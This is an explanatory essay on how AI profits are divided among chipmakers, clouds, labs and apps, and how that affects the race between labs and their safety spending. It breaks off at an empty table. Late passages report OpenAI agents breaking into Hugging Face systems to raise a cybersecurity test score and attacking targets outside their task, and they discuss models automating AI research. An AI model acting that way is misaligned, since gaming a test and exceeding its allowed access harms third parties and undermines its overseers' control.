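# How the division of AI profits affects the race between frontier labs and their capacity for safety work

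## The layers of the AI industry and two ways profits affect development

AI reaches users through a chain of companies. Some design chips, some fill data centers with those chips and rent out the capacity, some train models, and some make the products people use. Customers' money flows back along the chain toward the chip designers, and each company keeps part of it as profit.

A few of these companies are, or contain, frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. The labs compete to reach new capabilities first, and a common worry in AI policy is that this competition gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) observe that security experts who consider the business side of AI at all mostly focus on that worry, and give much less attention to how the companies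 make money. The division of profits matters because training and safety research are both expensive, and a lab can pay for them only with money it earns or gets from others.

### The layers

The AI industry has four layers. The bottom layer is chips, where Nvidia dominates. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft buy the chips, house them and rent out the computing capacity. Labs such as OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train the models. Application companies sell products that run on a model, usually one that another company trained. Cursor, a coding assistant, started out by sending programmers' requests to various labs' models.

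Gertz and Kilcrease treat chips and clouds as a single infrastructure layer. Separating them makes profits easier to trace, because the labs mostly deal with cloud providers rather than chipmakers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest.

Some companies profit from AI because they control distribution to users, an advantage that cuts across the layers. Microsoft has Windows and its office software, and Meta has Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. These companies can put an AI feature in front of a huge number of people whether or not they trained the best model.

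Google designs its own chips, runs one of the three largest clouds, trains the Gemini models and owns both a search engine and an office suite. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* calls it the only company native to all four layers, but others are expanding into more of them. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, rents data center capacity to Anthropic, and in June 2026 it bought Cursor's developer for $60 billion in stock. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom. The layers are therefore better understood as activities than as separate sets of companies. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, competitors, investors and customers.

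### Revenue, gross margin and operating profit

Revenue is everything a company's customers pay it. It is a poor measure of who benefits from AI, because the same dollar counts as revenue for the application company, then the lab, the cloud company, and the chipmaker.

Gross margin is the percentage of revenue that remains after the direct cost of delivering the product, which for a lab is mostly the computing needed to run its model for customers. Operating profit is the amount left after the company also pays its other operating costs, including salaries, marketing and research, which covers training the next model. A lab can therefore earn a high gross margin on its current model and still lose money overall, because it spends more on training the next one than the current one brings in after delivery costs.

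The lab cannot easily skip the second expense, research. Gertz and Kilcrease write that within a few months of release, a leading model will probably face both a better closed rival and an open-weight model of similar quality, which anyone can download and run. Research is then closer to a recurring expense than a one-time investment. They cite analyses that found current models probably unprofitable once both research and running costs are counted. Since they wrote in May 2026, the picture has improved for at least one lab, depending on the measure of profit. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion, an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion and a net loss of $80 billion. Tully (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that most of the loss came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which cost the company no cash.

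### Three uses for the same chips

A lab's largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run models. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its compute among three uses. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running a finished model on jobs people pay for, such as answering a question or writing a program. Capability research means building stronger models and looking for better ways to build them. Safety research tries to reduce the chance that a model does harm. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), it includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

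If *i*, *x* and *s* are the shares of compute that go to customers, capability research and safety research, then

*i* + *x* + *s* = 1,

and any increase in *s* has to come out of *i* or *x*. The two sources have different costs. Taking compute from customers costs the lab sales but leaves its development dates alone. Taking it from capability research slows the frontier, though by less than one might expect. Gan's baseline assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so that halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was.

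The rivalry between uses is real at the labs and not just in the algebra. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", in a passage of its share prospectus that Gan quotes, and adds that demand has historically exceeded the capacity available. (The pool may be less fungible than that. In the same filing Anthropic warns that it could find itself holding leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.)

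Only rough estimates exist of how labs divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest covers capability research, safety work, free users and the company's own use of its models. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the big training runs that produce a named model take a minority of research compute. The rest of that compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release.

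Two things ease the competition among the three uses of compute. First, a lab's total compute grows. If it doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a constant 5 percent share gives safety research twice as much compute after six months. Second, serving customers brings in money to rent next year's chips, so using compute for customers this month may help pay for research later. Higher profits can increase a lab's compute in this way, but they do not determine how the lab divides it.

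### Financing and incentive

Profits can affect a lab's behavior in two ways. The *financing effect* is the effect of profits on how much money a lab has to spend on training or safety. The *incentive effect* is the effect of expected future profits on how fast the lab wants to develop AI. The incentive effect depends on the *commercial prize*, which is the extra future profit a lab expects from reaching a capability before its rivals do.

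The two effects often don't move together. A lab without current profits can still race for large future ones, provided that investors believe in those future profits and advance the money. In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the company had "no idea how we may one day generate revenue". By 2026 it had committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for the year, according to Epoch AI, although the investor documents that Gertz and Kilcrease cite projected no profit before 2030. If investors lost their belief in future profits, current profits would matter much more.

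A company can also earn large profits and spend much of the money on things other than AI development. In one quarter of 2026, Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks.

The prize can also be avoiding a loss, rather than improving on today's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic expects to lose out to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research. A lab in that position has a strong reason to hurry even if its margins are thin. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also will not slow its development alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. This suggests defining race intensity as how much faster labs develop AI than they would under a rule binding all of them. Fast progress by itself is not evidence of a race in this sense, since labs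 might choose to move quickly under a common rule too.

Both effects bear on a lab's safety capacity, which includes staff, compute, money and the authority to delay a model. Profits can pay for researchers and chips, but the authority to delay is harder to buy. The larger the potential profits, the more each month of delay costs the people who would have to approve it.

### Following 100 dollars

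In a hypothetical example, a customer pays $100 for an AI application. The application company pays a lab to use its model, the lab pays a cloud company to run the model, and part of that payment covers the chips the cloud company bought from a chipmaker. Excluding their payments to one another, the four companies spend a fixed total of $40 to do the work. The prices they charge one another determine how the remaining $60 is divided as profit.

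| Company | Own costs | Receives, if labs have the upper hand | Left over | Receives, if labs are squeezed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $15 | $100 | $5 | $100 | $30 |
| Lab | $5 | $80 | $45 | $55 | $5 |
| Cloud company | $10 | $30 | $5 | $45 | $5 |
| Chipmaker | $10 | $15 | $5 | $30 | $20 |

The amount left over is what a company receives minus its own costs and what it pays the next company down. For the lab, this is the money available for research before it takes any profit.

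When the lab has strong bargaining power, it charges the application company $80, pays $30 for computing and has $45 for research. When its bargaining power is weak, competitors can nearly match its model, so it can charge only $55. Scarce chips also raise its computing bill to $45, and it has only $5 for research.

The gap in research compute is wider than nine to one because the squeezed lab also pays more for each chip it rents. Its $5 buys one-ninth of the compute needed to serve the customer, while the other lab's $45 buys one and a half times the compute needed to serve the customer. The other lab therefore gets 13.5 times as much research compute, which would make its research about 3.7 times as fast on Gan's square-root assumption. If each lab gave a tenth of its research money to safety, the squeezed lab would spend 50 cents and the other $4.50, though the arithmetic doesn't show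 that either lab would choose a tenth.

So far the example shows only the financing effect. Suppose both labs want to match OpenAI's split in 2025 and use as much compute for research as for customers. For every $100 that customers spend, the lab with the upper hand needs $30 for research compute and can pay it out of its own $45. The squeezed lab needs $45 and must raise $40 of it from investors. If investors expect a large enough prize, they will provide the money, and the two labs will do the same amount of research. The division of profits will have made the squeezed lab dependent on investors but hardly changed its speed.

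A lab that sells its own application keeps the leftover money that would otherwise go to a separate application company, as well as its own. A company that owned all four layers would keep the whole $60 however it set its internal prices, and Google comes closest to owning all four. A distribution owner such as an app store would take its commission before any of the others were paid.

### Where profit has settled so far

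Much of the profit has gone to chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, with a gross margin of 74.8 percent and operating income of $77.5 billion, or about 67 percent of revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to figures Mowshowitz gives.

This does not mean that $67 of every $100 an AI user spends goes to Nvidia, because some of its profit is in effect an advance on spending by future customers. More than half of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter, $60.1 billion, came from the largest cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and such companies build capacity for expected as well as existing demand. Gertz and Kilcrease make the related point that the whole chain must eventually earn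 its money from end users. Nvidia's margin may also have begun to slip, since its forecast for the following quarter is 71 to 72 percent.

People who agree on these figures still disagree about whether more of the profit will move to the labs and what would happen if it did. Some think profitable labs would race faster, because they would have more money and more to win, and would concentrate control over AI in very few hands. Others argue that only a lab with healthy profits can afford to spend heavily on safety and hold back a model that isn't ready. Still others expect chipmakers, application companies and distribution owners to take most of the profits, leaving the labs dependent on outside funding.

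## The case that profitable labs speed the race and concentrate control

The case against very profitable labs starts from a feedback loop. A lab that earns more from its customers than it spends on serving them can put the difference into a larger training run. That run produces a better model, customers switch to it or pay more for it, and the revenue funds an even larger run. A competitor that loses those customers has less to spend on its next model. If the loop is strong, it leaves fewer companies in control of the technology. It also speeds up development, because the leader's budget keeps growing and its competitors have to find money to match it.

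### From profit to the next model

The loop's strength depends partly on how much research progress extra money buys. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a lab that doubles its research compute speeds up its research by only about 41 percent. The loop therefore compounds only if a modest quality advantage brings in a lot of revenue.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by the company's standards, and attributes this largely to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' in practical use. Seasonal demand and customers' objections to how one model retained their data may also have contributed. If model quality was the main reason, customers respond to it within months, which helps the leading lab but also allows a lab that catches up to win customers back.

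Profit is less closely tied to training, because labs can also spend investors' money. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock offering and an accompanying private sale in November 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). That is roughly 72 times its adjusted operating profit for the first half of the year. At this stage, profit may matter most because it helps persuade investors to fund the next training run.

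### Why high training costs favor a few firms

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, attribute the tendency toward a small number of labs to the labs' cost structure. A lab pays a very large sum to train a model, regardless of how many customers it has. It pays a smaller sum to adapt the model to each kind of work, and comparatively little each time a customer uses it.

Suppose training costs $10 billion and each unit of use costs $1 to deliver. A lab that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $2 per unit, while a lab with an equally good model that sells only 2 billion has an average cost of $6. At a price of $3, the larger lab makes $10 billion and the smaller one loses $6 billion. The same model can check code, edit text and plan holidays, so a lab can spread its training costs over many industries.

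High fixed costs limit how many labs a market can support, and Korinek and Vipra worry that the limit is falling. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year over fifteen years. Let *M* be the amount customers pay all the labs in a year, minus the cost of serving them, and let *F* be the yearly cost of staying at the frontier. The number of labs that can cover their costs is then at most

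*M* / *F*.

If *M* is $60 billion and *F* is $10 billion, the market can support six labs. If *F* triples every year while *M* only doubles, the market can support four labs after one year and two after two years. If *M* quadruples instead, the number rises to eight after one year.

Korinek and Vipra think it unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. Even at the pace of its slow quarter, Anthropic's revenue would more than quadruple in a year, growing faster than compute spending has historically. But this doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic is only one part of the market and few companies grow that fast for long.

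Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets hoping to earn monopoly profits, and they lost money for years until the one or few that survived did so. Korinek and Vipra see a similar motive in AI, where the eventual rewards could be so large that it is "understandable that companies are racing to pursue incumbency". This is the incentive effect, in which the prospect of a concentrated market makes labs hurry now.

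The comparison is imperfect because a social network becomes more useful as more people join, while someone who uses ChatGPT gains little from other people using it. User data helps improve models, but Korinek and Vipra think quality depends more on money and people. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, so a lab that can afford more chips can also hire them more easily.

### When models do the research

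A stronger version of the argument adds another loop, in which a lab with better models than its competitors can use them to develop the next generation faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and think it could keep widening the leader's advantage unless progress becomes harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its owner ends up with a monopoly.

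Their example in November 2024 was Google's announcement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90 percent of code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

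Neither number measures how much faster the research goes. A lab can write far more code without learning proportionally more, and the 26 percent is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the rise within six months is still striking.

Automation should also let a lab buy faster progress with the same profit. Korinek and Vipra note that the supply of people able to build frontier models barely responds to pay in the short run, because the expertise takes years to acquire. A lab with extra money could outbid its competitors for those people, but the industry as a whole could not quickly get more of them. Once models do much of the work, a lab can get more research labor by renting more chips.

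Anthropic regards this automation as necessary to keep up with its rivals, but it warned of the risks in an amendment to its prospectus on November 2, 2026. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes the amendment. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. The company had concluded that no current model crossed the threshold, but wrote that it might reach it soon, judging from internal measurements and its expectations for its next models. It also acknowledged that models might improve faster than it could develop and test safeguards, and that it had noticed past large speed-ups only after they happened.

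Skeptics can reasonably say that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that a company selling shares has reason to call its next product momentous. But it has less reason to admit that it overlooked changes in the speed of its own research. Anthropic also wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, and that it was considering changing its safety policy to guarantee human control.

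### Nadella's warning about a few models

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued against concentration on political and economic grounds in his June 14, 2026 essay "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". He worries that the labs could end up with most of the value that other companies now create.

In opening paragraphs reprinted in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026), Nadella writes that earlier digital systems enhanced what people could do, whereas AI makes possible "a real cognitive loop" between people and machines. Waters (2026) explains in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* that a company's AI system can learn continuously from its employees, procedures and past work. Knowledge that once set the company apart can then become part of the system.

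It therefore matters a great deal who owns what the system learns. Nadella fears a world in which companies in every sector are "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* summarizes his concern as a few models absorbing the expertise of whole industries, so that most companies lose what makes them valuable. Nadella compares the disruption to outsourcing in the early years of globalization.

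"Stable" in the title refers to political stability. If a few models take all the value, Nadella writes, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". He instead proposes what he calls a frontier ecosystem, in which companies build their own learning systems around AI models without basing their strategy on access to any one model. The aim, as quoted in The Tribune's *Building a frontier ecosystem over models essential for global economic value*, is that "value flows broadly across every company, every industry, and every country".

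This would suit Microsoft well. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, observes that Microsoft "is the ecosystem business", owning the software people work in, the tools developers build with and the places where companies keep their data. If models became interchangeable, customers would keep more of their knowledge and pay Microsoft to store it. *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) interprets the essay as a rebuke to OpenAI and Anthropic from a company worried about losing its own business to them.

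However, Microsoft would share in the labs' profits if Nadella's fears came true. It had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and it was among the buyers in Anthropic's private share sale.

Ojha thinks Nadella is probably right, even though the argument serves Nadella's interests. The harder problem is timing, because the political backlash that Nadella gives reason to expect against a few dominant labs could come after they had pulled far ahead. His fear also assumes that customers have no good alternative. If several labs offer similar models, a company that dislikes one lab's terms can switch to another, unless switching costs too much.

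### Who controls a profitable lab

Concentration would be less worrying if many people had a say in what a dominant lab did. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could perform any cognitive task a human can, whoever controlled it would have power well beyond the economy. Anthropic's share structure shows who might hold that control at one highly valued lab.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

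| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | Yes | 49.9 percent of the general shareholder vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
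| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Shareholders elect the other three directors. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, no matter how much stock is sold to the public, so they decide those elections whenever most of them agree. If most of them cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that a founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and still have a say in how the Class F share votes.

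Large investors get no such influence from their shares. Amazon and Google together owned about 28 percent of Anthropic's stock after the offering, but none of it carried general voting rights. Zinner notes that suppliers do have rights under their financing and leasing contracts, but this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust's power has several limits, even though its four of seven board seats appear to give it control.

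Anthropic's Trust has four director seats to fill, but its control over one of them, the "designated" director, is limited. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on the committee. The founders elect three directors and the Trust can freely choose three, so the designated seat could decide who has a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

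Vacancies can also affect who controls the board. In October 2026, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, so its appointees held three of the six filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that the Trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice, but they do not themselves decide whether to release a model. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed for the article, had seen no explicit requirement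 to leave that decision to the board.

A board can also fail when it tries to use its formal authority. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the episode is not a direct test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. But it shows how hard it is for directors to prevail when employees and investors oppose them.

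Anthropic's arrangement protects the company from shareholders who want faster returns, which could make it easier to delay a model. But it gives that protection to a small group with a large financial interest of its own. Each co-founder held about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. Their pledges to give away 80 percent of their equity reduce that interest but don't eliminate it.

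### Whether a lead can last

These concerns would matter less if no lab could stay ahead, and so far none has stayed ahead for long. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs with models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which people compare two models' answers. The top model had only a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked model on a given request. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

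Competition also held down prices. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought the leading labs were barely covering the cost of running their models. If that were normal, the labs would never earn the profits that the feedback loop depends on.

These comparisons date from 2024, and labs' finances have improved since then. But Anthropic's weak third quarter suggests that the lead was still open to challenge in 2026. Gertz and Kilcrease likewise expect a better rival to appear within months of a model's release.

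The record counts against a prediction of monopoly, but a few companies could still control the industry, even if the lead often changes hands among them. Korinek and Vipra treat xAI's rise as proof that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough, but very few people can spend as much as Musk did.

The race also seems fast when leads are short. OpenAI released seven updates in the 20 months after GPT-4, repeatedly doing so soon after another lab took first place in the ranking. A company with a secure monopoly would have had less reason to hurry. The two halves of the case against profitable labs may therefore describe different stages, with intense competition now and concentration later.

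Those who expect concentration reply that automated research could make past experience a poor guide. Suppose two labs have the same amount of compute, and Lab A starts three months before Lab B. Each lab takes 12 months to develop its first new generation of models, and every generation halves the time needed for the next. When A finishes its first generation, B is three-quarters of the way through its own. A finishes its second generation in month 18 and its third in month 21, just as B finishes its second. A's lead is still three months, but it has grown from a quarter of a generation to a whole one.

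With a gap that large, A could attract most of the customers. If it spent the extra revenue on compute, its lead measured in months would also start to grow, and B would find it harder to convince investors that it could catch up. The ordinary feedback from profit to training would reinforce the feedback from better models to faster research.

The example leaves out what a trailing lab can learn from the leader by hiring its staff, studying its published results and using its released models in research. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could make this learning easier by requiring labs to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. They add a safety caveat, since openness can also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. A leader that kept its strongest model for internal use would prevent competitors from using it in their own research.

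Progress might also become harder as fast as the models become more useful. Each generation would then take about as long as the last, and the gap would not widen. Anthropic's figures show that models are taking over more of the research, but not whether its lead over other labs is growing as a result.

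## The case that profitable labs can afford more safety

The money that lets a lab train a larger model can also pay for safety research, or cover the lab's expenses while it finishes testing a model it could already be selling. A lab that is about to run out of cash may have to sell the model before testing is finished.

People who favor profitable labs make four arguments, about a careful lab's influence over its rivals, its ability to wait, its customers' preferences, and the chances of an industry agreement to slow down. Each depends on a different assumption, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

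### Staying at the frontier

Anthropic builds AI even though it believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. In Claude's constitution, its statement of how its model should behave, the company calls this choice "a calculated bet" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

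Anthropic's bet requires revenue because frontier models are expensive to build, and the company thinks some safety research can only be done on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that slowing down to study the risks of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Current models can, so he considers them a "gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong.

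Strong models can also do some of the safety research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Agents running on Claude closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method. At that price, an outside group able to rent a similar model could have run the experiment too, so it is better evidence for giving safety researchers access to strong models than for making any particular lab rich.

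The other half of the bet is that a careful company can change how its competitors behave, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top". Competitors can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may copy its practices to attract the same employees. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but thinks it could mislead competitors about what recruits want, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for.

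The bet succeeds only if Anthropic improves other labs' safety by more than it increases their speed. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty, writing that the leader has the most influence but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing when that required a sacrifice, and sometimes has not.

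Amodei adds in a footnote that a company can still exert some of this influence without being the leader. Mowshowitz responds that if second place is good enough, a safety-minded lab has no need to push the frontier forward. Second place is expensive too, so Amodei's argument still justifies seeking a lot of revenue, but not the largest possible lead. The premise that powerful AI is coming regardless was also easier to defend when Anthropic was small, because a leading lab partly decides how soon it comes.

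### Cash to survive a delay

Delaying a model's release costs a lab money. The lab earns nothing from the new model while it waits, and customers of its old models may leave for a competitor's better one, but the lab still has to pay salaries and rent on its chips.

Suppose two labs each have $4 billion a month in such costs and earn $3 billion a month from existing models after the cost of serving customers, so each loses $1 billion a month. Both then delay a new model and lose customers, which cuts each lab's monthly earnings to $2 billion and doubles its loss. A lab with $60 billion in the bank can continue for 30 months. A lab with $3 billion runs out in about six weeks, unless it can persuade investors to put in more money without a new model to show them. A third lab with the same costs that earned $5 billion a month before the delay, and also lost $1 billion of that, would break even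 and could wait as long as its remaining customers stayed.

Anthropic has this kind of financial slack. According to Mowshowitz, its October prospectus showed that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its stock market debut on November 19 raised $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

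The timing fits the argument, but other cases suggest that a lab can hold back without being profitable. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in April 2026, after the model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. Gertz and Kilcrease's paper discusses that decision and describes frontier models as probably unprofitable. OpenAI, whose investor documents projected no profit before 2030, also paused training in 2026. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced the pause.

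These labs could afford to wait because investors had given them cash. High margins can also supply cash, but selling shares creates expectations among investors. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) raises the concern that the two leading companies will hurry because they must pay off debts and justify their valuations. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. Shareholders who bought based on that document may object when the company incurs those costs.

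Anthropic's reserves also look smaller beside its obligations. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had on hand in October. It can meet them only if sales keep growing or investors keep contributing, so a long delay would be much harder to afford than a short one. The lab can offset some of the cost of a training delay by using the chips to serve customers or run other research in the meantime.

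Financial slack makes a delay possible, but the argument also depends on the people in charge wanting one. They could spend the same $60 billion on a larger training run.

### Buyers who pay for reliability

If customers pay more for safe models, a lab can increase its profit by making its models safer. Gertz and Kilcrease examine this possibility by dividing AI demand into four markets by type of user. The strength of the incentive depends on how much of the harm from a bad model falls on the user.

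Businesses, which the CNAS paper calls the enterprise market, have fairly strong reasons to care about AI safety. If an AI system disrupted an electricity company's service, the company could suffer lasting damage to its reputation and perhaps face lawsuits. Large companies also have technology and security departments that watch for strange behavior. People in the industry generally expect businesses to become the most lucrative customers, and Gertz and Kilcrease find this hopeful because labs might then compete to show that their models are reliable. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses. OpenAI depends more on consumers, but it projects that businesses will provide around 40 percent of its revenue by 2030.

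The same caution could keep the market small, because company lawyers may ban AI or allow only trivial uses. Gertz and Kilcrease cite Census Bureau surveys in which 18 percent of US businesses used AI and only slightly more expected to use it within six months.

Consumers have weaker reasons to demand safety. They may worry about a breach that exposes their own data, but they have little reason to care whether an app makes cyberattacks on other people easier. Few want to study how a company handles their information, and companies that rely on advertising or small subscriptions gain most by keeping people engaged. Lawsuits could give those companies another reason to be careful, but the law is unsettled. Section 230, the US law that shields websites from responsibility for what users post, probably doesn't cover text a model writes. Courts are already hearing cases about people who killed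 themselves or others after intensive conversations with chatbots.

Governments may be the most demanding customers, especially for military work, where an unpredictable system can get people killed. They bear more of the damage from a catastrophe than any private buyer does, and their purchasing rules can become industry standards. But governments can also use their buying power to weaken safeguards. Gertz and Kilcrease point to Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military and law enforcement uses.

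In the fourth market, a company uses its AI internally. A trading firm might keep a model that picks stocks well, and labs already use their models to write code for the next ones. With no outside customers, a company may decide that it needs fewer safeguards, even though someone could later leak the model. Gertz and Kilcrease imagine a biotech company that automates its research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Keeping a model inside the company does mean that fewer people can misuse it.

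The argument that customers will reward safety is weakest for models used inside the labs. Labs use models internally to speed up AI research, where no customer can reject them. A pause in general release, like the one Anthropic announced in November, keeps new models from outside customers but does not by itself limit how the company uses them.

Even buyers who want safety have trouble telling which products are safe. Labs publish a "model card" describing each new model's abilities and test results, but they use no common format and write mainly for other developers. Outside testers such as Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models' abilities and behavior, write mostly for researchers. When a business chooses between two applications, both may run on the same model, or on models the business knows little about. Even some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general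 liability policies because they cannot measure the risk.

This uncertainty can make safety improvements unprofitable. Suppose a lab spends $2 per unit of use on making its model more reliable, which saves the customer $3 in expected losses. A customer who could verify the improvement would pay up to $3 for it, so both sides could gain. But a customer who thinks only half the labs advertising such improvements have made them would pay at most $1.50. The lab would then lose at least 50 cents per unit on the improvement and would do better to drop it.

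Better information would solve that problem, but customers would still pay mainly for their own protection. A bank will pay to stop a model from mishandling its accounts, but it has much less reason to pay to stop the same model from helping a stranger attack a power grid. Gertz and Kilcrease call the benefit to national security from business demand imperfect but positive. The size of that benefit depends on whether the methods that make a model reliable at work also make it safe in the rare cases that no customer pays to address.

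### Agreeing to slow down

The last argument is that a few financially secure companies can reach an agreement that many struggling ones cannot. Three labs form three pairs that have to trust each other, while ten labs form 45. A company close to failure also has more to gain from breaking a promise, because it may not survive long enough to benefit from keeping it. Gertz and Kilcrease similarly suggest that a decentralized market could make it harder for companies to coordinate on safety, but they warn that a dominant provider could become too big for a government to let fail.

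Amodei's September 2026 essay turns the idea into a three-step plan for "pacing the frontier", in response to two concerns. He writes that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

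| Step | Who would act | What they would do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
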